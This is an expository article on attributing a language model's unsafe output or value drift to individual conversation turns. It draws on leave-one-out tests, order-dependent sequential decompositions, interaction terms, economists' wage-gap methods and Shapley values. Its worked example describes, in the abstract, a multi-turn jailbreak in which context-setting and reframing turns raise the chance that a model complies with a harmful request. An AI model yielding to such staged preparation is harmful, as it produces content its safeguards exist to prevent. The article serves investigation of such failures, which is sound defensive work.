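# Order dependence when attributing model behavior across conversation turns

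## How credit is given to conversation turns, and why the order matters

Turn-level attribution divides responsibility for something a language model did among the turns that led up to it. A turn is one message from the user, the model or a tool, and the model generates each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far. Investigators usually want an attribution after a conversation, which can run to dozens of turns, has gone wrong. The model may have given a response that its safety training should have prevented (a jailbreak), or it may have come to express values, a persona or commitments that it did not express at the start (value drift).

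Picking out the worst-looking message in a transcript is an unreliable way to find which turn led to the model's behavior. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary in isolation can mean something very different alongside earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, add that an early turn may set up something that matters only once later turns escalate. According to *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a failure can also show up at one step even though a different step did more to bring it about.

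So investigators experiment, which is fairly easy because a chat model carries nothing over from one reply to the next. The software around it supplies the history each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, tells programmers to send the full conversation with every request (an option still in beta lets the server hold it for a few minutes). It also says that the earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same basic arrangement. Anyone with access can therefore edit a conversation and submit it again. For example, an investigator can blank out turn four, request the final reply again, and see whether it changes.

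### Scoring edited conversations

The comparison needs an outcome score, a number that measures the behavior under investigation. A natural choice is the probability that the final reply is unsafe. Subramanian and colleagues use an unsafe score assigned by a judge model. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the log-probability that the model would produce a particular recorded response. *LOTAPO* (Zhu, Wu and Wang, 2026), which trains models to answer questions through several rounds of searching, uses the average log-likelihood of the correct answer. Scores based on log-probabilities require access that commercial services typically do not offer, as *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out, so an outsider often has to sample many replies and grade them.

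The subset score, v(S), is the outcome score when the investigator keeps the turns in the set S and blanks the others, either by deleting them or by replacing their content with something neutral. For a conversation with turns A, B and C, v(ABC) is the score of the conversation as it happened, v(AC) is the score with B blanked, and v(none) is the score with all three blanked. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) defines the same quantity for AI agents that act in several steps, as the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in S stay as they were and the agent decides the remaining steps again. Three turns have eight subset scores, ten turns have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million.

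A turn's marginal contribution to a set of other turns is the change in the subset score when the turn is added to that set. In a three-turn conversation, each turn has four marginal contributions, one for each possible set of other turns, including the empty set. In a ten-turn conversation, each turn has 512. Much of the difference between attribution methods is in which of these contributions they report.

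The leave-one-out effect of a turn is its marginal contribution when added to all the others, which is how much the outcome score falls when that turn is removed from the full conversation. Subramanian and colleagues label their data this way, replacing a user turn with a neutral alternative and running the conversation again. They count a fall of 0.40 or more in the unsafe score as strong evidence that the turn contributed to the unsafe outcome. The method is popular partly because a conversation of n turns needs only n edited runs plus the original.

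Sequential decomposition instead starts with every turn in the conversation blank. The analyst restores the turns one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the score. Removing C, then B, then A from the full conversation gives the same credits as adding A, then B, then C, because both pass through the same versions. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (Christiansen, 2023) describes a general weakness of this procedure, which is that each ordering of the factors gives its own decomposition and theory does not identify any one of them as correct. Economists encountered this problem when trying to explain wage gaps and inequality, and call it path dependence. Economic historians use the same term for a different idea, that early events lock in later ones.

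### Accounting order, chronological order and presentation order

The word "order" can mean three things in this setting, and mixing them up causes real confusion.

The accounting order is the order in which the analyst adds or removes turns when assigning credit. The chronological order is the order in which the turns occurred. The presentation order is the order in which the text appears in the model's input.

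Suppose an analyst adopts the accounting order C, B, A. She scores the conversation with only C intact, then with B and C, then with all three. The model never receives C before B. When B and C are intact, the conversation still begins with the blank in A's place, followed by B and then C. Zhu and colleagues state that their procedure puts a fixed placeholder where the deleted search was and keeps every other search in its position.

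Moving C to the top of the conversation would be a different experiment, because the model would receive a new text. Its score could be higher or lower, and none of the eight subset scores would predict it. Path dependence comes from how the turns combine, not from the model's sensitivity to the order in which it reads them. Even if a model responded identically to every arrangement of the same messages, the decomposition could still change with the accounting order.

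Crediting turns in chronological order is appealing because it follows what happened. If an analyst accepts only that order, each turn's credit is the score just after it minus the score just before it, as *SPRM* (2026) proves for steps of reasoning. The analyst still needs to justify accepting only that order.

### A conversation with three turns

Take a conversation in which turn A sets up a context, turn B reframes that context, and turn C makes the request that the model ought to refuse. The model's short replies in between stay the same in every version. The outcome score is the probability that the final reply is unsafe, and the eight subset scores are these:

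| Turns kept | none | A | B | AB | C | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Without the request, nothing unsafe happens. The request alone produces unsafe behavior one time in ten. Adding either piece of preparation raises that to three in ten, and adding both raises it to eight in ten. The amount to explain is v(ABC) − v(none) = 0.80.

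Under the accounting order A, B, C, restoring A changes nothing, restoring B changes nothing, and restoring C moves the score from 0 to 0.80. The request receives all the credit. Under the order C, B, A, the request comes first and receives 0.10, the reframing lifts the score from 0.10 to 0.30 and receives 0.20, and the context lifts it from 0.30 to 0.80 and receives 0.50. The full list is:

| Accounting order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C | Sum |
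|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B, C, A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| C, A, B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| C, B, A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Depending on the order in which turns are credited, an analyst could correctly calculate that the request accounts for all of the unsafe behavior or one eighth of it, and that the context is irrelevant or the largest single contributor. These figures have no sampling error, so collecting more replies would not narrow the range.

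Every row adds up to 0.80, and it is easy to take this as a sign that the decomposition has found something. It would happen for any scores whatever. For the order A, B, C the three credits are

[v(A) − v(none)] + [v(AB) − v(A)] + [v(ABC) − v(AB)].

When the three turns' credits are added, v(A) and v(AB) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave v(ABC) − v(none). The intermediate terms cancel in the same way in the other five orders. Since the way credits are calculated guarantees this total in every order, reaching it is not evidence for any particular order.

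Methods that test each turn separately lack even this property. The leave-one-out effects are 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 for A, the same for B, and 0.80 − 0 = 0.80 for C. They sum to 1.80, more than twice the amount to explain. By the 0.40 threshold that Subramanian and colleagues use, all three turns would count as strong evidence. Adding each turn alone to the blank conversation instead gives effects of 0, 0 and 0.10, which sum to 0.10. Rescaling the leave-one-out effects into percentages (28, 28 and 44) only hides the surplus.

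### What the turns contribute together

The gap between 0.10 and 1.80 has a single source. Most of the 0.80 belongs to no turn individually; it appears only when particular turns are present together. An interaction is the part of an effect that appears only in company. For the pair A and C it is

v(AC) − v(A) − v(C) + v(none) = 0.30 − 0 − 0.10 + 0 = 0.20.

The pair B and C also has an interaction of 0.20, and the pair A and B has none. The interaction of all three turns is what remains of the total after subtracting the single effects and the pair interactions: 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.30. The 0.80 therefore splits into 0.10 from C alone, 0.20 from A with C, 0.20 from B with C, and 0.30 from all three. For larger sets, the interaction is likewise the set's score minus v(none), the single effects and the interactions of the smaller sets inside it.

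None of these amounts depends on the order in which turns are added. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) applies the same calculation, technically called the Harsanyi dividend, to cooperative games and notes that the interaction of two players is the same whichever is listed first. Order matters only when the analyst assigns the interactions to turns. An interaction affects the score only once every turn it involves has been added, so a sequential decomposition credits all of it to whichever of those turns is added last.

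That rule reproduces the table. In the order A, C, B, turn A adds nothing. Turn C adds its own 0.10 and completes the pair AC, which adds another 0.20. Turn B then completes both the pair BC (0.20) and the trio (0.30), so it receives 0.50. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, shows algebraically that with only two factors, the assumed sequence determines which one receives the joint effect.

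The rule accounts for the odd totals as well. A turn's leave-one-out effect includes every interaction the turn takes part in, so leave-one-out counts each pair twice and the trio three times: 0.10 + 2 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.30 = 1.80. Adding turns alone never counts an interaction at all, which leaves 0.10. Sequential decomposition counts each interaction exactly once, and the price is that the choice of recipient is arbitrary. (The Shapley value, a turn's marginal contribution averaged over every accounting order, divides each interaction equally among its members.)

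### When the order makes no difference

Every accounting order gives every turn the same credit exactly when every interaction between two or more turns is zero.

Half of this follows immediately. If turns don't interact, the credit each one gets is just its own separate effect, wherever it comes in the order.

For the other half, suppose that at least one interaction is not zero. Let T be a smallest set of turns with a nonzero interaction, and pick any turn i in T. Compare two accounting orders. In one, i comes first and receives only its own effect. In the other, the remaining members of T come first and i comes directly after them, so i receives its own effect plus every interaction it has with those turns. All of these interactions except that of T itself involve fewer turns than T, so they are zero by the choice of T. Turn i therefore receives its own effect plus the nonzero interaction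 of T, so its credit depends on the order.

The argument depends on the claim that a turn added late is credited with its own effect plus all its interactions with the turns already present. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding identity for language model components in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, where the effect of removing one component after others equals the effect of removing it alone plus all its interactions with those already removed. Their proposition concerns attention heads (small units that move information between positions in the text), but the algebra holds for any quantity that has a value for every subset of items, including subsets of conversation turns.

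A turn that doesn't interact with any other turn gets the same credit in every order, even if the other turns depend on one another. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three variables, in which the outcome contains a separate term for the first variable, a separate term for the second, and the product of the second and third. The first variable makes the same difference whichever others are present, but the third makes a difference only when the second is present.

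Agreement between two or three orders does little to show that the condition holds. In the example, A receives 0.50 under both B, C, A and C, B, A, which could lead an analyst to stop checking too early. A complete check requires the scores for all subsets of turns, which is feasible for three turns but not for thirty.

Whether the order matters also depends on the scale of the outcome score. Suppose a reply is unsafe 10% of the time when turns X and Y are both blank, and that X doubles this probability and Y triples it, each regardless of the other. The four scores are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and the interaction is 0.60 − 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.20, so the order matters. On a log scale, the two effects add, the interaction is zero, and every order gives the same result. A study that uses log-probabilities and one that uses the rate of unsafe replies could therefore reach opposite conclusions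 about the same conversation without an error in either. Probabilities also cannot exceed 1, so if each of three turns alone would raise the score from 0 to 0.50, their effects cannot add, and some interaction must be negative.

The interactions in a real text probably very rarely all vanish. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) extracts interactions between the words of a model's input and usually finds between 50 and 150 salient ones in a single sample. Those interactions are within one passage, not between conversation turns, but splitting a text into messages is unlikely to make them disappear. Liaw and colleagues warn that fast approximate methods for attributing an output to parts of a prompt can fail when those parts interact non-linearly.

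### Turns that need each other and turns that can replace each other

The sign of an interaction determines which position in the order gets more credit. In one example, two turns, X and Y, have a total of 0.80 to explain and a score of 0 when both are blank.

| | X alone | Y alone | Both | Interaction | Credits in order X, Y | Leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y need each other | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | +0.80 | X 0, Y 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
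| X and Y can replace each other | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.80 | X 0.80, Y 0 | 0 and 0 |

When an effect requires several turns together, the turn added last gets all the credit. Naszodi compares this to instant coffee, where a sequential decomposition attributes the pleasure of the drink to either the water or the powder, depending on which is added second. Shah describes the same problem in agent failures that require two bad steps. If the investigator tests each step while keeping the other one bad, each appears fully responsible and their effects sum to about 2. If the other step is free to come out well, neither appears responsible and the effects sum to about 0.

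When two turns can substitute for each other, the one added first gets all the credit and the later one gets none. Leave-one-out gives both turns zero credit, which is a worse error for an investigator than double-counting because both turns drop out of the inquiry. An analyst who removes turns instead of adding them has to reverse the order, since the first turn removed corresponds to the last one added.

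In the A, B, C conversation, no interaction is negative, so each turn gets the most credit when it enters last. But if v(ABC) is lowered from 0.80 to 0.30 and the other scores stay the same, a second piece of preparation adds nothing once the first is in place. The three-way interaction becomes 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.20 − 0.20 = −0.20. A and B can now replace each other once C is present, so the order C, A, B gives A 0.20 and B nothing, and the order C, B, A does the reverse. If A and B both enter before C, then C, the request, gets the entire 0.30.

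The leave-one-out effects in this altered conversation are 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.30 for C. They sum to 0.30, exactly the amount to explain, but blanking A and B together cuts the score from 0.30 to 0.10. Turns can interact even when the total is correct, because positive and negative interactions can offset each other. An investigator who looked only at the leave-one-out effects might wrongly conclude that the preparation was irrelevant and that nothing interacts.

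Researchers who study the insides of language models have known both patterns for some time. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats them as logic gates. In an AND arrangement, both components must work, so damaging either one changes the output, and repairing only one when both are damaged does nothing. In an OR arrangement, either component suffices, so damaging one does nothing, but repairing one when both are damaged restores the output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the problem of order. If a search removes connections one at a time and permanently discards any whose removal changes nothing, it will discard whichever of two interchangeable connections it tries first. The remaining connection then looks indispensable, so the order of testing determines which one gets the credit.

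Gong and colleagues report results for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a task that requires it to end a sentence with the right name. Removing the three attention heads chiefly responsible lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Testing one head at a time therefore understates the damage, whereas testing one turn at a time overstated it in the original A, B, C conversation.

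For conversations, the evidence is more suggestive than firm. The main dataset of Subramanian and colleagues includes 1,217 unsafe conversations. Of these, 632 contained at least one passage whose replacement lowered the unsafe score by 0.40 or more. In 579, the researchers found no passage that met even their weaker threshold of 0.25. Interchangeable turns would produce this result, but so would several other causes. The researchers tested only selected passages, and some of the conversations may not have been unsafe to begin with. In the held-out part of the data, both human annotators confirmed the unsafe outcome for 84.2% of the conversations with strong evidence, but for only 41.9% of those without a supported passage. Blanking turns in pairs and larger groups would help separate these explanations, because the effect of interchangeable turns appears only when all of them are blanked.

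## What economists found when they added explanatory factors one at a time

Labor economists often divide a gap among its causes. The gap may be between the average wages of men and women, or between income inequality in two different years, and the causes may be education, experience, union membership or the tax system. A sequential decomposition switches the causes one at a time from their state in one group or year to their state in the other. Economists have done this with survey and census data since the 1970s, so their results show how much path dependence matters in practice.

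### Two ways to split a wage gap

The standard tool is the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973. Its only two factors are the workers' characteristics, such as years of experience, and the returns to those characteristics, meaning how much more a worker earns for each additional year. Economists estimate the returns by fitting a separate linear regression to each group. A group's average wage then equals its average characteristics multiplied by its returns.

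Let x_M and x_F be the average characteristics of men and women, and β_M and β_F their returns. The wage gap is x_Mβ_M − x_Fβ_F. Giesecke and Jann, in *The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition*, derive the split by subtracting and adding back x_Fβ_M, the average wage women could expect if employers paid them like men:

x_Mβ_M − x_Fβ_F = (x_M − x_F)β_M + x_F(β_M − β_F).

The first term, called the explained part, comes from differences in characteristics, and the second, the unexplained part, comes from differences in returns. Economists have often read the unexplained part as discrimination, although it also includes the effects of differences in any characteristic missing from the data.

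The economist could just as well subtract and add back x_Mβ_F, the wage men could expect if employers paid them like women:

x_Mβ_M − x_Fβ_F = (x_M − x_F)β_F + x_M(β_M − β_F).

The group whose returns appear in the explained part is the reference group. It is men in the first version and women in the second. Suppose that men have 12 years of experience on average and earn $2 an hour for each year, while women have 10 years and earn $1.50 for each. The four possible combinations give these hourly wages:

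| | Women's returns | Men's returns |
|---|---|---|
| Women's experience | $15 | $20 |
| Men's experience | $18 | $24 |

If the economist switches experience first and returns second, experience accounts for $3 of the $9 gap and returns account for $6. In the reverse order, experience accounts for $4 and returns account for $5. Choosing a reference group is therefore the same as choosing the order in which to switch the factors. The $1 difference between the two orders is the interaction between the factors, 24 − 18 − 20 + 15 = 1, or in symbols (x_M − x_F)(β_M − β_F).

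In real data, the interaction can be large enough to change which factor appears to explain more of a gap. *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* (Biewen, 2013) compares wages in the German services sector with wages in the rest of the economy. The gap is 0.145 on a log scale. Differences in characteristics alone account for 0.083, differences in returns alone for another 0.083, and the interaction for −0.021. The interaction is negative partly because women earn less in services and also make up more of the workforce there. Characteristics explain 57% of the gap if the interaction is counted with returns, and 43% if it is counted with characteristics.

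### When the reference group reverses the conclusion

Economists have known since 1973 that the two versions give different numbers. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, asked whether they can also support different conclusions. Using records of intensive care patients, they tried to explain the gap between men's and women's in-hospital death rates with measurements at admission, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output. To imitate researchers with access to different samples, they made 139 subsets of the patients and decomposed the gap both ways in each subset.

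One subset contained patients with a moderately raised heart rate. Men in this group died more often, by 3.5 percentage points. The decompositions, with standard errors in parentheses, were:

| Component | Women as reference | Men as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Explained part | 0.021 (0.007) | −0.007 (0.011) |
| Unexplained part | 0.014 (0.025) | 0.042 (0.025) |
| Whole gap | 0.035 (0.023) | 0.035 (0.023) |

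With women as the reference, men's condition at admission explains 60% of the gap, and a doctor might investigate why men arrive sicker. But with men as the reference, their condition appears to protect them slightly. The interaction is −0.028, four fifths the size of the gap. It arises because several measurements predict mortality in opposite directions for the two sexes, so the same difference between patients raises predicted mortality under one set of coefficients and lowers it under the other.

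The −0.007 is well within sampling error of zero, and so is the total gap by the usual standard. A careful analyst would therefore report an effect of admission condition under one reference and no detectable effect under the other. Both calculations are correct and use the same patients, so the disagreement is serious, though weaker than a contradiction between two firm findings.

Across the 139 subsets, at least one of the two components changed sign in 27 with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a transformer trained to make predictions from tables of data. The reversals were significant at the 5% level in 2 subsets with linear regression and 19 with TabPFN. One of those 2 is the raised-heart-rate subset, where only one of the explained parts differs detectably from zero. Signs reversed more often with the more flexible models, but all the subsets come from one cohort, so they are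 not 139 independent tests.

More data would not necessarily prevent reversals, because Quintero and colleagues prove that they occur even when the analyst knows the true averages and coefficients. If the coefficients were spread evenly over a symmetric range, half of all possible combinations would reverse the explained part. Real coefficients are not spread this way, because something that raises mortality in men usually raises it in women too. With linear regression, the explained part changed sign in only 11 of the 139 subsets, and reversals were rare in US labor force data. The researchers recommend always reporting both versions.

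One possible defense of picking a single version is that each answers a different question. *Graph-based causal variance decompositions* (2026) makes this case for a related method, which divides the variance of an outcome among several sources and also depends on the order. For example, if the analyst puts patients' medical characteristics ahead of their group membership, the method credits the group only with differences that remain among comparable patients. Quintero and colleagues doubt that this defense always works. In comparing two hospitals, neither direction seemed more natural to them, and they could not even see that the two corresponded to different policy questions.

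For conversations, the defense is partly convincing. In the three-turn example, where A sets a context, B reframes it and C makes the harmful request, it is sensible to ask how much the request added after A and B (0.80) or what it would have done alone (0.10). But neither number measures the request's share of the blame.

### Reweighting a whole distribution

Wage inequality rose sharply in the United States from the late 1970s, and a method for decomposing averages could not explain it. According to *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010), this rise was the main reason economists developed decompositions for other statistics. In one of the most influential studies, John DiNardo, Nicole Fortin and Thomas Lemieux (1996) divided the change in the US wage distribution among unionization, workers' individual attributes, the minimum wage, supply and demand, and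 a remainder.

Economists did much of this by reweighting. Suppose half of all workers belonged to a union in the first year and a quarter in the second. To estimate what the first year's wages would have been with the second year's unionization rate, an economist counts each union member as half a worker (0.25/0.50) and each non-member as one and a half workers (0.75/0.50). In practice, she calculates the weights separately for workers with similar attributes, so that the reweighting changes union membership without changing the mix of ages or schooling. She can then recompute any statistic, including the median or a measure of inequality, and move on to the next factor.

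The order in which she takes the factors can matter even when each one has a fixed effect on every worker's pay. Imagine that everyone earns $10 an hour, plus $4 for union membership and $4 for a degree, and that union members are no more or less likely than others to have degrees. Between two years, union membership falls from 50% to 25% and the share of workers with degrees rises from 20% to 40%. The average wage and the share of workers earning less than $14, who are those with neither a union nor a degree, are:

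| | Average wage | Share earning less than $14 |
|---|---|---|
| First year | $12.80 | 40% |
| Only unionization changes | $11.80 | 60% |
| Only degrees change | $13.60 | 30% |
| Second year | $12.60 | 45% |

The decline of unions lowers the average wage by $1.00 and the growth in degrees raises it by $0.80, whichever the economist takes first. For the share of low-paid workers, the order matters. If she takes unions first, their decline adds 20 percentage points and the growth in degrees subtracts 15. If she takes degrees first, their growth subtracts 10 points and the decline of unions adds 15. This interaction comes from counting how many workers fall below $14, because losing a union premium puts a worker below that line only if she also lacks a degree. The two factors don't interact in any individual worker's pay. The same thing can happen when a grader marks replies as safe or unsafe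 according to a cut-off on an underlying scale.

In their survey, Fortin and colleagues consider it nearly a solved problem to split a change in inequality into a part due to workers' characteristics and a part due to the wage structure, once the economist has chosen which group or year supplies the wage structure. Dividing the first part among individual characteristics is harder. If wages are linear in the characteristics, the average wage is a sum with one term for each characteristic, but a median or an inequality index can't be broken up this way, so the effect of changing one characteristic depends on how the others are already distributed. They describe the reweighting methods that give each characteristic its own share as "generally path dependent".

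The survey also presents a method in which order doesn't affect the credit each characteristic receives. It replaces each worker's wage with a number measuring how that worker influences the statistic, then fits an ordinary linear regression to those numbers. The result is only a local approximation. In the example, a regression fitted to the first year would credit the decline of unions with 20 points and the growth in degrees with −10. Those credits sum to 10 points, but the share of low-paid workers rose by 5.

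Biewen describes an extreme case of order dependence from his earlier study of incomes in East Germany after reunification in 1990, when unemployment rose steeply and the income gap between people with and without jobs widened. Adding the higher unemployment to the near-socialist income structure of 1990 has almost no effect on the distribution, because being out of work reduced people's incomes only slightly. Adding it to the later income structure has a very large effect. An economist who added unemployment first would therefore conclude that it hardly mattered. Similarly, in the three-turn conversation, the context contributes nothing until the request is present.

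### When the explanatory variables are correlated

Economists also add factors one at a time inside a regression. They estimate the wage gap with no other variables, then add education, then occupation, and record how much the gap shrinks at each step. Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, warns that this is misleading when the added variables are correlated, because the change in the gap at each step then depends on which variables the economist has already added. He shows that the order matters in data from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a long-running US survey.

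Research on the wage gap between Black and white Americans suggests that the credit a factor gets could be positive in one order and negative in another. Lang and Manove (2006), in *Education and Labor-Market Discrimination*, observe that Black workers get more education than white workers with similar scores on a test of cognitive skills. Adding education after controlling for the test score makes a substantial wage gap reappear. But Black workers had less schooling on average, so adding education first would tend to narrow the gap.

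*How much do Covariates Matter?*, from the documentation for the statistics package PyFixest, includes a worked example on the gender gap in earnings. In its US sample of 4,165 observations, men earn 0.474 more than women on a log scale, or about 61% more. Controlling for six covariates reduces the gap to 0.410. The table divides the 0.064 reduction among the covariates in three ways: adding ethnicity last, adding it first with the other five in the same order, and using Gelbach's method.

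| Covariate | Ethnicity added last | Ethnicity added first | Gelbach's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.000 | −0.014 | 0.001 |
| Experience | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Occupation | −0.019 | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| Industry | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Year | −0.004 | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Ethnicity | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.023 |
| Total (before rounding) | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Adding a single covariate first instead of last increases the amount of the gap attributed to it by nearly three quarters. The reordering also changes education's estimated role from irrelevant to masking part of the gap.

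Gelbach's method uses the standard formula for omitted-variable bias, which gives the change in a regression coefficient when the economist leaves out relevant variables. The full regression is

log wage = a + βG + b₁X₁ + … + b₆X₆ + error,

where G is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the X's are the covariates. (A covariate with several categories, such as year, really needs several terms.) The errors in such a regression average zero among men and zero among women. Taking the average for men and subtracting the average for women therefore gives

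raw gap = β + b₁d₁ + … + b₆d₆,

where d₁ is the difference between men's and women's averages of the first covariate, and so on. The reduction in the gap is the raw gap minus β, so it splits exactly into six products, one for each covariate. Each product multiplies how much men and women differ in a covariate by how much that covariate pays in the full regression. Neither number depends on a sequence.

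The ethnicity row shows the problem with the stepwise version. The figures imply that men in the sample are in the higher-paid ethnic category about 17 percentage points more often than women. In the full regression, that category has a wage premium of 0.133, and 0.17 × 0.133 is about 0.023. When ethnicity is the first covariate added, its premium is 0.227 because it also includes pay differences attributable to covariates not yet in the regression, and 0.17 × 0.227 is roughly the 0.038 in the table.

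The method has a drawback even for wages. The full regression measures the value of education among people in the same occupation and industry, so if education leads to better-paid occupations, it attributes that benefit to occupation. An economist who wants to attribute this indirect effect to education needs a different calculation.

A more basic obstacle for conversations is that the method requires a coefficient for each factor that stays the same whatever the values of the other factors. In the three-turn conversation, restoring the context A raises the probability of an unsafe reply by 0, 0, 0.20 or 0.50, depending on which other turns are intact. An investigator could still fit a linear model to the eight subset scores by least squares, but it would give A and B coefficients of 0.175 each, C a coefficient of 0.375, and the blank conversation a score of −0.175, which is impossible for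 a probability. It would also predict a score of 0.55 for the full conversation, when the actual score is 0.80. Adding terms for each pair of turns and for all three together would correct the fit, but those terms are the interactions, and the investigator would again have to decide which turns to credit with them.

### Reporting the interaction separately

Biewen's decomposition lists interactions separately from the effect of changing each factor alone, so it doesn't require choosing an order for the factors. He argues that when an interaction appears only because both factors changed, there is rarely a good reason to assign it to one of them or divide it between them. In Naszodi's example of instant coffee, this method would attribute all of the pleasure of the drink to the interaction and none to the water or the powder.

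Biewen applies the method to the rise in German income inequality between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006. He separates changes in what the labor market paid for workers' characteristics, changes in the tax system, and all other changes. Each alone would have produced 35%, 25% and 49% of the rise, respectively. The interaction between the labor market and tax changes was −12%, and the remaining interactions were small and statistically insignificant.

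The interaction is negative because the labor market changes moved more people to the bottom of the income distribution, where most people pay no income tax. The tax reforms mainly cut rates for people who do pay it, so they increased inequality less once fewer people were paying. Depending on the order, sequential decompositions of the same data attribute 22% to 35% of the rise to the labor market and 13% to 28% to the tax system. Averaging over every order, which Anthony Shorrocks proposed as a general remedy, gives 29% and 20%. A policymaker could not learn from the ranges or the averages that the effect of the tax reforms depended on what was happening to wages.

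Naszodi applied the same approach to marriage, using census data from five countries between 1977 and 2011. She divided changes in the share of equally educated couples between people's preferences and the supply of partners at each education level. In Romania from 1977 to 1992, changing preferences alone reduced the share, but assigning the interaction between preferences and supply to preferences would have made their estimated effect positive. In the US and Portuguese data, this choice made so little difference that a researcher looking only at those countries might have thought it unimportant.

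In the three-turn conversation, Biewen's method attributes 0.10 to the request alone and the remaining 0.70 to combinations of turns. This accurately describes a jailbreak that depended on preparation, and it is more useful than attributing one eighth of the effect, or all of it, to the request. The split stays the same if the investigator merges A and B into one block of preparation. The block alone has no effect, the request alone still has an effect of 0.10, and their interaction is 0.70.

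The method's list of terms grows quickly, from 7 for three turns to 1,023 for ten, and someone deciding which message a safety filter should have caught may still want a ranking of single turns. The method also doesn't specify a starting point, and the results depend on it. In the wage example with $24 and $15, an economist who starts from women's wages finds separate effects of $3 and $5 and an interaction of $1. One who starts from men's wages finds separate effects of $4 and $6 and an interaction of −$1. Both versions add up to $9. For a conversation, starting from the complete transcript instead of the blank one makes the separate effects leave-one-out effects, which raises the request's own effect from 0.10 to 0.80.

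### From wage data to conversations

Some of the economists' difficulties arise because they have only historical data. They cannot observe an economy with the old tax system and the new labor market, so they estimate it, usually by assuming that changing one factor leaves the rest alone. Fortin and colleagues give abolishing unions as a counterexample, since it would probably also change the wages of workers who never belonged to one. An investigator with access to a language model can submit the edited conversation and measure the score directly. This measurement reliably shows how the model responds to that text, but the text may not be a conversation that could ever have taken place.

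Gelbach's problem of correlated covariates also disappears in such an experiment, because the investigator chooses which turns to blank and can test every combination. The problem returns if she instead fits a regression to thousands of recorded conversations to find which kinds of message precede unsafe replies. Users who set up a role-play may also tend to flatter the model, and then the effect attributed to flattery depends on whether role-play is already in the regression.

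The choice of reference group also differs between the two settings. An economist can defend starting from either men or women, since both are real populations. A turn-level decomposition instead compares a real conversation with an artificial transcript in which the investigator has replaced the turns with placeholders. A different placeholder could change every score except the one for the complete conversation.

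Interactions also occur between conversation turns, and their size has to be measured. In the economists' cases, they range from negligible to large enough to reverse the sign of an effect. Conversations may be among the harder cases. Biewen points out that when two factors change only slightly, their interaction is the product of two small numbers and nearly vanishes. Economists can sometimes use this by splitting a long period into many short ones and adding up the results, as statisticians do with chained price indices. But blanking a whole message is a large change, and there is no obvious way to split the removal of a harmful request into small steps.

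## Averaging over every order

An analyst with no reason to prefer one accounting order can use all of them and credit each turn with its average contribution across them. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players produce a joint total and need a rule for dividing it. In a conversation, the players are the turns and the total is the amount to explain.

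In the three-turn example, the context (A) receives credits of 0, 0, 0, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.50 across the six orders, an average of 0.20. The reframing (B) also averages 0.20, and the request (C) averages 0.40. The averages add up to 0.80 because the credits in each order add up to 0.80.

### The formula and its axioms

Ten turns have 3,628,800 orders, but nobody has to go through them one by one. A turn's credit depends only on which turns come before it, not on how those turns are arranged, so many orders give the same number. Grouping them produces the usual formula for the Shapley value of turn i in a conversation of n turns:

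φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other turns, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of turns in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the turns in S come before i. For A, that fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone and 1/3 for B and C together, so

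φ_A = 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.20 + 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.20.

Each set size has the same total weight, regardless of how many sets of that size there are. In a ten-turn conversation, a turn's contribution to the blank conversation has a weight of 1/10, and its contributions to the 126 possible sets of four other turns have a combined weight of 1/10.

Shapley proved that his is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

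- The credits add up to the total.
- A turn that never changes the score, whatever else is present, receives nothing.
- Two turns receive equal credit if they make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither of them. This is symmetry.
- If the outcome score is the sum of two other scores, such as the grades of two judge models, each turn's credit is the sum of its credits for the two. This is additivity.

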